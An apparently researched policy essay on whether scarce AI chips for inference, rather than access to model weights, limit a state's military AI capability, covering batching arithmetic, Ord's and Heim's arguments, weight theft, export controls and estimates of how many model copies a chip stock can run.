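# Inference computing as a limit on AI military power

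## What it takes to run a model, and why holding the weights may not be enough

Inference means running a trained AI model to get output from it, such as an answer, a computer program or a plan. It takes specialized chips, data centers to house them and a great deal of electricity, and a few states hold most of the chips. The model is a file that a thief can copy or a company can post online for anyone to download. Some writers on AI policy have concluded that in a war the chips would matter more than the file. On this view, a state that obtained a powerful model but could run only a few hundred copies would stay far behind a state that could run millions. The philosopher Toby Ord and the policy researcher Lennart Heim have each argued for parts of this view. Good measurements exist for the engineering claims behind it, but mostly not for the claims about war.

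### Weights and chips

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially an enormous collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and then produce humanlike text. The weights encode much of what the model has learned. American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access, while other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an "open-weight" model, alter it and keep it.

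Running a model takes chips as well as weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development, which produces the weights, and deployment, in which many copies of the model can run at once. It stresses that a trained model is easy to share and that one party's use of it doesn't reduce another's, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep others from using.

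A thief who has a model's weights needs very little else to run it, according to RAND (2024), an American research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft. The thief would still need computing for inference and the model's architecture, the design that fixes how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. That price is out of date, but the reasoning still holds for a criminal with one task in mind. It applies much less to a government that wants a million copies working day and night, because that government has to find the chips as well as the money.

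### How a model answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, about four for every three words, and it answers in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt at once and save intermediate results for each in a store called the KV cache. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chips fetch the weights and the cache from memory, do the arithmetic and add the new token's results to the cache. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand rounds of these steps.

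Fetching the weights tends to take longer than the arithmetic. AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor. It accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Even this memory takes time to read. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick in the field, holds 80 gigabytes (GB) and needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of it once, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*. If weights filled that memory and every round needed all of them, the chip could complete at most 42 rounds a second, however fast its arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages for a trillion-weight model and finds that arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode.

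### One server to start

To run fast, a model needs chips with enough memory to hold its weights. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), takes up 500 GB. That is too much for one H100, but a server with eight of them has 640 GB, which leaves about 140 GB for caches. Each chip holds an eighth of the weights, 62.5 GB, and the chips pass intermediate results to one another over fast links. Six chips could not hold all the weights, so the server would have to fetch the rest from ordinary memory or disk in every round, which is much slower.

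Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, comes close to this textbook case. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing center Discoverer, reports that the 4-bit file takes up 594 GB on disk, needs about 640 GB of chip memory and takes two to four hours to download. Real 4-bit files take up more than half a byte per weight because developers usually compress only part of the model. Nvidia did this with its own 4-bit version, according to the model card for *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*.

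Eight 80 GB chips are a tight fit in practice. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, calls them the smallest practical setup for a brief test. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, the guide for a widely used serving program, specifies chips with at least 140 GB each. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, the guide for a rival program, lists eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips as a tested setup. One server is still enough, but one with memory to spare needs newer chips than the H100.

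The minimum hardware needed to run a model grows with the model's size. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, or about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it barely fits into one server of eight B300 chips, and on the slightly older B200 it needs at least sixteen chips. Any state, and a great many companies, could still buy or rent one or two servers.

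### Batching

Memory speed limits how much a server can do once it is running. In the example above, each H100 reads its 62.5 GB in about 19 milliseconds, so the server completes at most about 53 rounds a second. If it serves only one request, it writes 53 tokens a second while most of its arithmetic units sit idle. But once a processor has read a weight, it can use it for many requests, even a hundred, with almost no extra reading. Operators therefore process many requests together, which engineers call batching.

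Hundreds of "copies" of a model, each working on its own task, usually share one set of weights in memory. Each copy adds only its own cache.

Epoch AI calculates the gain from serving many users at once for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, a recent Nvidia design, running Kimi K2.6. Reading the weights for a thousand rounds takes 868 milliseconds, and reading the cache adds about half a millisecond for each user with a prompt of 8,000 tokens. A hundred users get their thousand-token answers in about 918 milliseconds. Eight hundred users get theirs in about 1,268 milliseconds, so the rack does eight times the work in 38% more time. At around 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more users only slows everyone down. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to 130 users.

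These are ideal figures. When Epoch fitted its model to 111 real test runs, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. That cut the estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The penalty for small batches is milder than the simple calculation suggests, because Kimi K2.6 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. With only a few users, the chips can skip many of the other weights.

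Caches also limit how many requests a server can handle at once. By Epoch's figures, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 280 MB, so the 140 GB left over in the example server has room for about 500 such requests. It has room for only about 30 requests of 128,000 tokens, an ordinary length for an AI agent working through a large body of code. Discoverer caps its server of eight H200s at 256 simultaneous requests.

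### Why large operators pay less

A server costs the same per hour whether it handles one request or five hundred, so the cost per token falls as more requests are processed together in a batch. The chip designer Reiner Pope told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the economics can be "a thousand times worse" without batching. But larger batches slow the output each user receives. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compares each chip's output with the speed each user sees, which operators have to balance. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives the best available combinations for several popular models.

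Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) reports that spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many servers also raises output, both per server and in total. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes such a setup for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using twelve servers with 96 H100s in all. Each server generated 22,300 tokens a second, at a cost of $0.20 per million tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek itself charged customers.

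Ninety-six chips is not many. The savings from scale seem to be large up to a few racks of chips, with less reason to expect much more beyond that. Batching requires many requests at once, but they can all come from one customer, and a defense ministry with a few hundred agents at work could fill a server by itself. A middling power might therefore pay nearly as little per token as a superpower, but it lacks the chips to generate as many tokens in total.

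### A million copies

Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if every one of them served Kimi K2.6. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If each working copy of the model generates 35 tokens a second without pause, about the slowest speed chatbot users accept, a million copies would generate 35 million tokens a second.

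| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all 3.4 million chips, per second | Chips needed for a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens | about 6,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens | about 20,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens | about 240,000 |

The answer varies 40-fold with the length of the material each copy has to read. Agents on long tasks belong toward the bottom of the table, though the last figure is probably too high for them. Epoch assumes that every request is processed from scratch, but an agent's next step usually begins by repeating the previous one, and serving software such as vLLM can keep the cache and skip most of the rereading. Even so, while eight chips are enough to run this model, a million copies need at least thousands of chips and quite possibly tens of thousands. A million is a round number that nobody has derived from a military need.

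Analysts compare fleets built from different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which measure peak arithmetic speed relative to one H100. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The unit is an imperfect measure of inference capacity because decode depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

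A count in H100-equivalents can understate what a state with modest processors and good memory is able to run. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) used a server of H20s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Handling one request at a time, the server generated 271 tokens a second, against 383.7 reported for the far more powerful B300. LMSYS credits careful software work for the narrow gap, and serving many requests at once might well widen it. Epoch now publishes a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

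### The argument in four premises

The claim that chips will limit military power, even when weights spread, comes down to this:

1. Weights spread cheaply.
2. Every working copy of a model uses chip time.
3. Military effect grows with the number of copies, or with the amount of reasoning that each copy does.
4. A few states hold most of the chips and can withhold them from others.

Conclusion: fewer states have effective capability, meaning what they can do with the copies they can run at once, than hold the weights.

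By 2024, RAND had identified at least one leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and nobody could undo it. Open release has since made theft unnecessary for any state willing to wait a little. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The newest closed models are harder to steal because, as RAND notes, the size of their weights makes theft easier to spot and prevent.

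The second premise is the firmest of the four, and engineering measurements settle it. But the chip time needed per copy keeps falling. In one common technique, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in a single round. In vLLM's tests, this raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Epoch AI also expects smaller models to match today's best ones quickly. A stock of chips too small for some military purpose this year may therefore be large enough in two years.

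The third premise is about war, so facts about tokens and memory can't establish it. Establishing it requires tests that give a model more or less computing for the same task, such as breaking into a network, and record what changes. It also requires evidence of what armed forces actually do with AI. The premise clearly doesn't apply to some uses. Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through chips, make an exception for specialized military AI that takes little computing, and a model small enough to run on a chip inside a drone doesn't need a data center. If the benefit levels off after a few thousand copies of a model, having enough chips to run millions adds little.

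The fourth premise is that a few states hold most of the chips and that owners can withhold them. Counts of chips test the first claim. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is part of a set of counts that cover how much AI computing exists, who owns it and who uses it. The gaps can be wide even between great powers. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. The record of export controls, smuggling and remote access (using chips in someone else's data center over a network) tests the second claim.

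Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had the model's weights but not enough computing capacity to run the copies it needed. A week later it published the weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that the release would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. A state that holds a model's weights could likewise run it on chips rented abroad, but the chips' owners might stop renting to it in a war.

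Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. They show that a state with more chips can run more copies of a model, which is a difference of degree. Fewer states will have effective capability than hold the weights only if there is a threshold of computing below which a model makes little military difference, and some holders fall below it. Nearly every holder would meet a threshold of a single server, but very few would meet one of a million agents reading long documents.

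## The theoretical argument and its weak steps

Most of the theory behind these premises comes from Toby Ord and Lennart Heim, neither of whom was writing mainly about war. Ord asked what happens to AI policy if a model's ability comes more and more from the computing spent on each answer. Heim asked what a country gains by having more chips than its rival. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, and some evidence that weakens Ord's does not weaken Heim's.

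### Ord's argument

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) began with press reports from late 2024 that leading AI companies were getting only modest gains from more pre-training. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Shortly before those reports, OpenAI had announced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose as OpenAI let it use more computing on each question. Ord considered a future in which pre-training stays near the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and most further progress comes from using more computing when the model is run.

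He starts with an exchange rate between the two kinds of computing. Earlier studies had found that ten times the inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times the pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

*effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

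Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^24 arithmetic operations, and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four orders of magnitude. The sum is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 630 times as many operations. Ord rounds the sum to 27, which would mean 1,000 times as many.

The next step in the argument is that using more inference per task reduces the number of copies a company can run. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run it, and Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that they can run "millions" of copies. If each task now takes 100 times the inference, those chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so chips that would have run a million copies run ten thousand. Ord adds that one could equally say the number of copies stays the same and each works 100 times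 more slowly.

The hundredfold loss looks too large by Ord's own figures, at least for a fixed stock of chips. Under his rule, 100 times the inference is worth 25 times the pre-training. Companies usually scale up pre-training partly by making the model bigger, and a bigger model uses more computing for each answer. By the arithmetic in Ord's appendix, 25 times the pre-training means about five times as much computing per answer. The fair comparison is therefore between 100 times the computing per answer and five times, a 20-fold difference.

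Ord then turns to theft. A thief gets the weights for free but still has to pay for inference, and at the scale on which companies run leading models, inference costs far more than training did. His appendix allows a rough check. Leaving out constants and the later stages of training, the computing spent on a model over its lifetime is

*C ≈ N × D + d × N × I*

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training text, d the number of answers and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model at the level of GPT-4, Ord suggests a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. The thief skips the first term and pays the second. The table works out how much of the total that saves, before and after a hundredfold rise in inference.

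| Answers the thief wants | Share of computing saved at 1,000 tokens per answer | Share saved at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.99% | 99% |
| 100 million | 99% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |

Ord's conclusion holds for a thief who wants to run a stolen model about as heavily as a large AI company does, but a thief who wants to ask it only a million questions still avoids almost all of the cost.

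The conclusion is also about budgets. Theft saves the same amount in every row, the whole cost of training. And for a state without the engineers or data to train such a model, theft provides one it couldn't have had at any price. A defense ministry would probably care more about having the model than about the share of the total cost it avoided.

Ord applies the same reasoning to open-weight models. If users must pay for vast amounts of inference to get a capability from an open model, the model is less useful to them, and less dangerous in the wrong hands, than one that gained the same capability through pre-training, which the developer paid for.

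Ord softened the argument later that year in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). He says that more inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and he moves the assumed plateau in pre-training up to the level of GPT-5. He adds that some thieves would gain, because someone who wants information for a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few good answers, and heavy inference lets more models supply them. He also expects export controls on chips to work less well, because more operators can provide inference than can host a huge training run. That is hard to reconcile with the military claim, which needs chips to be both more important and easy to withhold.

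### Heim's virtual employees

Heim's version, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is simpler. He compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not in large numbers. China could likewise use part of its chips to train a model as good as any American one and still be unable to deploy it as widely. Heim asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues they have never met. He puts American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's and concludes that the United States can field proportionally more of these workers. The commentary's chart shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China, which is closer to six times.

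This argument does not depend on pre-training having stalled. A side with ten times as many chips as its opponent can run ten times as many copies of a model, however much computing each copy needs, as long as both sides run them equally efficiently.

The step from more copies to more useful work is doubtful. Ten times as many workers produce ten times as much only if the last one added does work as valuable as the first. Heim's examples are drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research, and he expects the gains to compound into economic strength and so into national power. That seems reasonable for an economy, which has many separate jobs to fill, but much less obvious for an air force with a fixed number of aircraft, where a thousand more planners may have no useful work to do.

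### Whether pre-training stalled

Ord's assumption was reasonable when he made it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pre-training computing than its predecessor.

That October, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure what had taken its place. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Only 6 of those points came from doing better with the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from writing up to 30 times as many. Across three tests, extra inference accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and the pairing is a guess,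 so the exact shares shouldn't be relied on heavily.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text before any later training. The measure is log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in the test text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower score means the model predicts the text better.

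Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. A model typically gives the correct next token a 40% chance at a score of 0.91 and a 47% chance at 0.76, where Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the scores hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and puts the break in February 2026. The score (lower is better) fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

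The graph calls for caution because the test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Ord also suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but doubtful. But other evidence supports the same conclusion as the graph. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model partly to "big bets" on pre-training, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Under Ord's scenario, better results should have required more tokens.

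Raschka would still like to see the scores plotted against the computing used in training, since the gains could come from better methods or from bigger training runs. Either way, the improvement is in the weights, so a thief who copies the file gets it. Ord's scenario fits 2023 to 2025 fairly well but 2026 badly, and stolen or published weights are now worth more than he expected.

Growth in inference per task may also mean less than Ord thinks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models use more computing partly because they take on bigger jobs. A project that would take a programmer a week needs more tokens than one that would take an hour. If an agent uses 100 times the tokens to do 100 times the work, the same chips run a hundredth as many copies but get just as much done. Redwood Research suspects that most progress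 in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its graphs use invented data, so this is an informed guess, but the distinction seems right. The amount of work the copies finish matters more than their number when judging a state's effective capability.

### A few vital tasks

Ord notes that a user could use 100,000 times the usual inference computing on only a small number of important tasks and get results like those of a much stronger model. By his rule, this would have about the same effect as 3,000 times the pre-training.

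A single server could do 100,000 times as much work as an ordinary answer requires. The eight-chip server described earlier can handle about 500 short requests at a time, so if an ordinary answer takes one minute, the larger job would occupy the whole server for 200 minutes. This assumes the work can be split into parts that run at the same time, such as many independent attempts at one problem.

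With most techniques, extra computing stops improving results at some point, and Ord doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference. But companies were quickly raising that limit. On one set of puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model, and o3's scores were still rising.

The gains are largest on problems whose answers someone can check, as in mathematics and programming, and on work that takes people a long time. Finding a flaw in an enemy's software fits that description because the attacker can test the flaw on a copy, but judging whether an enemy general is bluffing does not. Anyone with very few chips can therefore hope for a handful of excellent answers to checkable questions, but will struggle to get excellent answers to thousands of questions a day.

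### Moving the computing into the weights

Ord's second scenario largely reverses his first. The developer uses the extra inference during training to make a better model, rather than leaving the user to pay for it.

His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the company DeepMind built in 2017. Its neural network suggested moves for a given position, much as a strong player does by intuition. DeepMind paired the network with a search program that ran it thousands of times to look further ahead, and the network played far better with search than alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search, a step known as distillation, and repeated the cycle. By the end, the network with search had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

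The developer had to do the searching only once. Anyone who copied the final network would have a professional-level player that needed little computing power to run. If language models improve in the same way, theft and open release regain much of the value they lose in Ord's first scenario.

Whether they do is less clear. Ord's revised version says that no company had yet made the full cycle work for language models, which "should give pause". It also mentions reports that OpenAI may have used a more modest variant, running o1 many times to produce training material for o3. A state with more chips could do more of this and get better models sooner. But that advantage is in the weights, and it lasts only until they leak or somebody else catches up.

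### Older chips in scattered places

Training a large model works best with all the chips in one place. Inference is easier to divide, so Ord expects more of it to happen at smaller sites, where it is harder for governments to track.

Somala applies this to China in *Ban the H20*. After a rush to buy chips in 2023, many of the "10,000-GPU clusters" that Chinese firms advertised were collections of unconnected chips in different locations. Such collections are poorly suited to training a leading model but good enough to run one. Older chips also remain useful for inference because it depends heavily on memory. Somala estimates that a chip one generation behind may deliver 60% to 70% of the inference performance of a current one. A count of the newest chips would therefore understate how many copies of a model a state like China could run.

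He also makes the bolder claim that if export controls left China with a fifteenth of American hardware, but Chinese models ran 30 times more efficiently, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. The arithmetic is correct, but the advantage probably wouldn't last. Such efficiency comes largely from model design and software, and a rival can copy any method it can read about or find in published weights. Once the United States had copied China's methods, it would regain its fifteenfold lead. Somala answers that Chinese companies could keep future methods to themselves, which would help them for as long as the methods stayed secret.

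### Giving the military first call

A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to how many its armed forces would get. Suppose one state has ten times as many chips as another. If the first gives its military 5% of its chips and the second gives 50%, the two militaries have the same number.

Heim concedes much of this. He explains in his commentary that China can still train competitive models because it can dedicate enough chips to "individual high-priority projects", and an urgent military project would presumably qualify. In principle, there is also plenty of computing to redirect, since Epoch AI finds that organizations other than the top AI companies hold a lot of the world's AI computing.

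The larger state can do the same, and in a long war it probably would, which would return the ratio to ten to one. The choice also hurts the smaller state more, because it takes half the computing away from its factories, laboratories and logistics, which in Heim's account are where national power comes from, while its rival gives up a twentieth.

If running a tenth as many copies of an AI is much like running the same number at a tenth of the speed, a state with a tenth of its rival's chips can do in ten months what the rival does in one. Some results of that work stay useful, including weapon designs, war plans and, until they are patched, software flaws. A state with few chips could build up a store of these over years of peace. It couldn't store answers to questions that arise only once the fighting starts, such as where a particular convoy is.

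This objection greatly weakens the claim that a small stock is militarily useless, but I still expect the smaller state to be at a disadvantage in a long war.

### Narrow models

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, would say that this whole discussion is about the wrong kind of AI. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), they criticize American policy for assuming that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on the computing that went into it. They argue that much of what matters on a battlefield comes from small models built for one job, such as recognizing targets, combining data from several sensors or steering a munition. These models depend on specialized data and on how well a military fits them into its operations.

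Gupta and Reddie's main example is Ukraine, whose forces use models with millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. The other example is *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie also argue from cost. If a system worth thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one worth millions, the poorer side needs only "sufficient" capability and doesn't have to match its rival's data centers.

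The Ukrainian case is good evidence that some useful military AI needs almost no computing. The dataset is weaker evidence, because it shows what somebody wanted to build, not that the result works. The paper criticizes rules based on the computing used to train a model, whereas the claim about copies concerns the computing used to run one. A state could accept the paper's whole argument about training thresholds and still want many chips for inference.

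The two kinds of model also do different work. An image recognizer on a drone can't read captured documents or search a large body of code for flaws. Gupta and Reddie's own list of dangerous capabilities includes AI agents that find unknown software vulnerabilities and systems that produce tailored propaganda in bulk, and language models are well suited to both. They say they "do not claim that compute is irrelevant". The critique removes a large and visibly important part of warfare from the argument's scope, but how much inference a state can afford is still an open question for cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning.

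### What a tenth of the chips is worth

These disputes all depend on how military effect grows with the number of copies. There are three simple possibilities, and they have very different consequences for a state with a tenth of its rival's chips.

With proportional returns, each additional copy adds as much as the one before. Translating intercepted messages might work like this if all the messages were equally useful and there were always more to translate. With diminishing returns, each additional copy adds less, perhaps because commanders put the first copies on the most valuable jobs. With a threshold, copies achieve little until there are enough to finish the job, and any more add nothing.

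The table assumes that the larger state runs a million copies and the smaller one 100,000. For diminishing returns, it assumes that each tenfold increase in copies adds the same amount, starting from zero at one copy.

| How effect grows with copies | Smaller state's effect, as a share of the larger state's |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% |
| Diminishing | 83% |
| Threshold at 50,000 copies | 100% |
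| Threshold at 500,000 copies | 0% |

The result for diminishing returns depends heavily on the starting point. If the first 10,000 copies achieve nothing, the smaller state gets 50% instead of 83%.

Heim's virtual employees imply the first row. Gupta and Reddie's "sufficient" capability implies a low threshold. Evidence from AI research mostly favors diminishing returns, at least for more computing on a single task. In Ord's comparison of Claude models, scores rose at a steady rate only if the number of tokens kept multiplying. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive the same pattern from a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a search through a network of skills. The pattern isn't very impressive in itself. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord observes that o1's progress is hard to distinguish from brute force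 on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

By Ord's rule of thumb, cutting the inference computing for a task to a tenth has about the same effect as cutting pre-training computing to a fifth. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that pre-training computing grew roughly fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so the smaller state's disadvantage is about equal to one year of growth at that pace. Redwood Research suggests that on some easily checked tasks, eight times the computing might let a model handle jobs twice as long. At that rate, a model with a tenth of the computing could handle jobs nearly half as long.

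Thresholds appear in this research too. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe tasks on which larger models make no progress until they can reason step by step, after which performance jumps. But all of this research concerns how well a model does on one task when it gets more computing. It doesn't show what an army gains from a second hundred thousand copies working on other tasks, and there is no reason to expect the gain to be the same for code-breaking, logistics and propaganda.

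A fixed threshold would exclude the smaller state only for a while. If its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity to run agents did in the year to mid-2026, it would reach the larger state's present level in about a year and a half. But many military contests don't have fixed thresholds. An attacker looking for flaws in a network has to find one before the defender repairs it, so the number of copies the attacker needs depends on how many the defender is running. In such a contest, the smaller state could multiply its chips every year and get no closer to winning if its rival's stock grew at the same rate.

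## Calculations of how many copies a stock of chips can run

The size of the fleet that a state can run comes from a short formula:

*copies at once = chips assigned to inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second used by one copy*

Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens a second in response to 8,000-token prompts, or roughly 5,600 per chip. If each copy generates 35 tokens a second, one chip supports about 160 copies, and 10,000 chips could run about 1.6 million. Under the same estimate, one chip supports only about four copies when each has to read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it generates, so 10,000 chips could run about 40,000.

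Most published calculations of this kind come from Epoch AI, so they share methods and probably some errors.

### What moves each term

Few owners could put all their chips on inference, because training and research use the same hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, assigns only 6% of a leading company's computing to the AI systems that do its research. A government that wanted to run more copies would also have to collect chips from many owners. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

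Output per chip falls as models get bigger. Epoch AI finds that for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, generation speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of memory speed and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. A model four times the size therefore generates text about half as fast, and doubling the generation speed requires eight times the memory speed.

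Companies don't publish the size of their closed models, but prices give a hint. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost and that half of OpenAI's price is margin. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, and a given stock of chips could run about a quarter as many copies of it.

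The length of the material also matters, as the 40-fold difference above shows. Epoch based its middle case, 25,000 tokens, on data about coding agents, and its longest on the experience that coding sessions easily reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading earlier material. Caching this material avoids repeating the computation, but the cache occupies memory that another copy could have used.

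Speed per copy trades off against total output per chip. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack generated 48,929 tokens a second, or 31.9 for each request. With five requests, a system of the same type generated 160.9 tokens a second for each, about five times as many, but only 804 in total, about a sixtieth as many.

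A million copies can therefore produce very different amounts of text, depending on their speed. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will run about a million by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, at 500 words a second. That is about 670 tokens a second, 19 times the speed in Epoch's calculation. The forecast relies mostly on specialized inference chips to reach it. An army might pay for such speed to defend its networks against an attack, but not to translate an archive.

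Newer chips change the count more than anything except the choice of model and the length of the material. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results for a large model doing coding work. Each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, while each H200, a previous-generation chip, supported 1.4. By these figures, a million agents need about 17,000 GB300s and 16 megawatts, or 700,000 H200s and 385 megawatts. Nvidia has an interest in making its new product look good, and the gap would probably be smaller on a model better suited to the older chip.

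The calculation also depends on utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that operators get in practice. Before Epoch adjusted its model of inference to fit real test runs, the model overestimated their output fivefold on average, though by less for the runs with the highest output. Even those runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the figure of 400,000 tokens a second for a rack is an extrapolation. A chip holder new to running inference might get considerably less output, at least at first.

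### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

In October 2026, Jason Li used this kind of arithmetic for Epoch AI in *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* He started with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, one of the main bottlenecks in making AI chips. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply, by value, in 2025, so a forecast of memory shipments puts an upper limit on the number of chips.

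Li and Bye (2026) summarize Li's calculation in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Li used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build, given that a GB300 carries nearly 290 GB of memory. He then multiplied the number of GB300-equivalents by the number of agents each can run at once, counting one continuously running session of a model as one agent.

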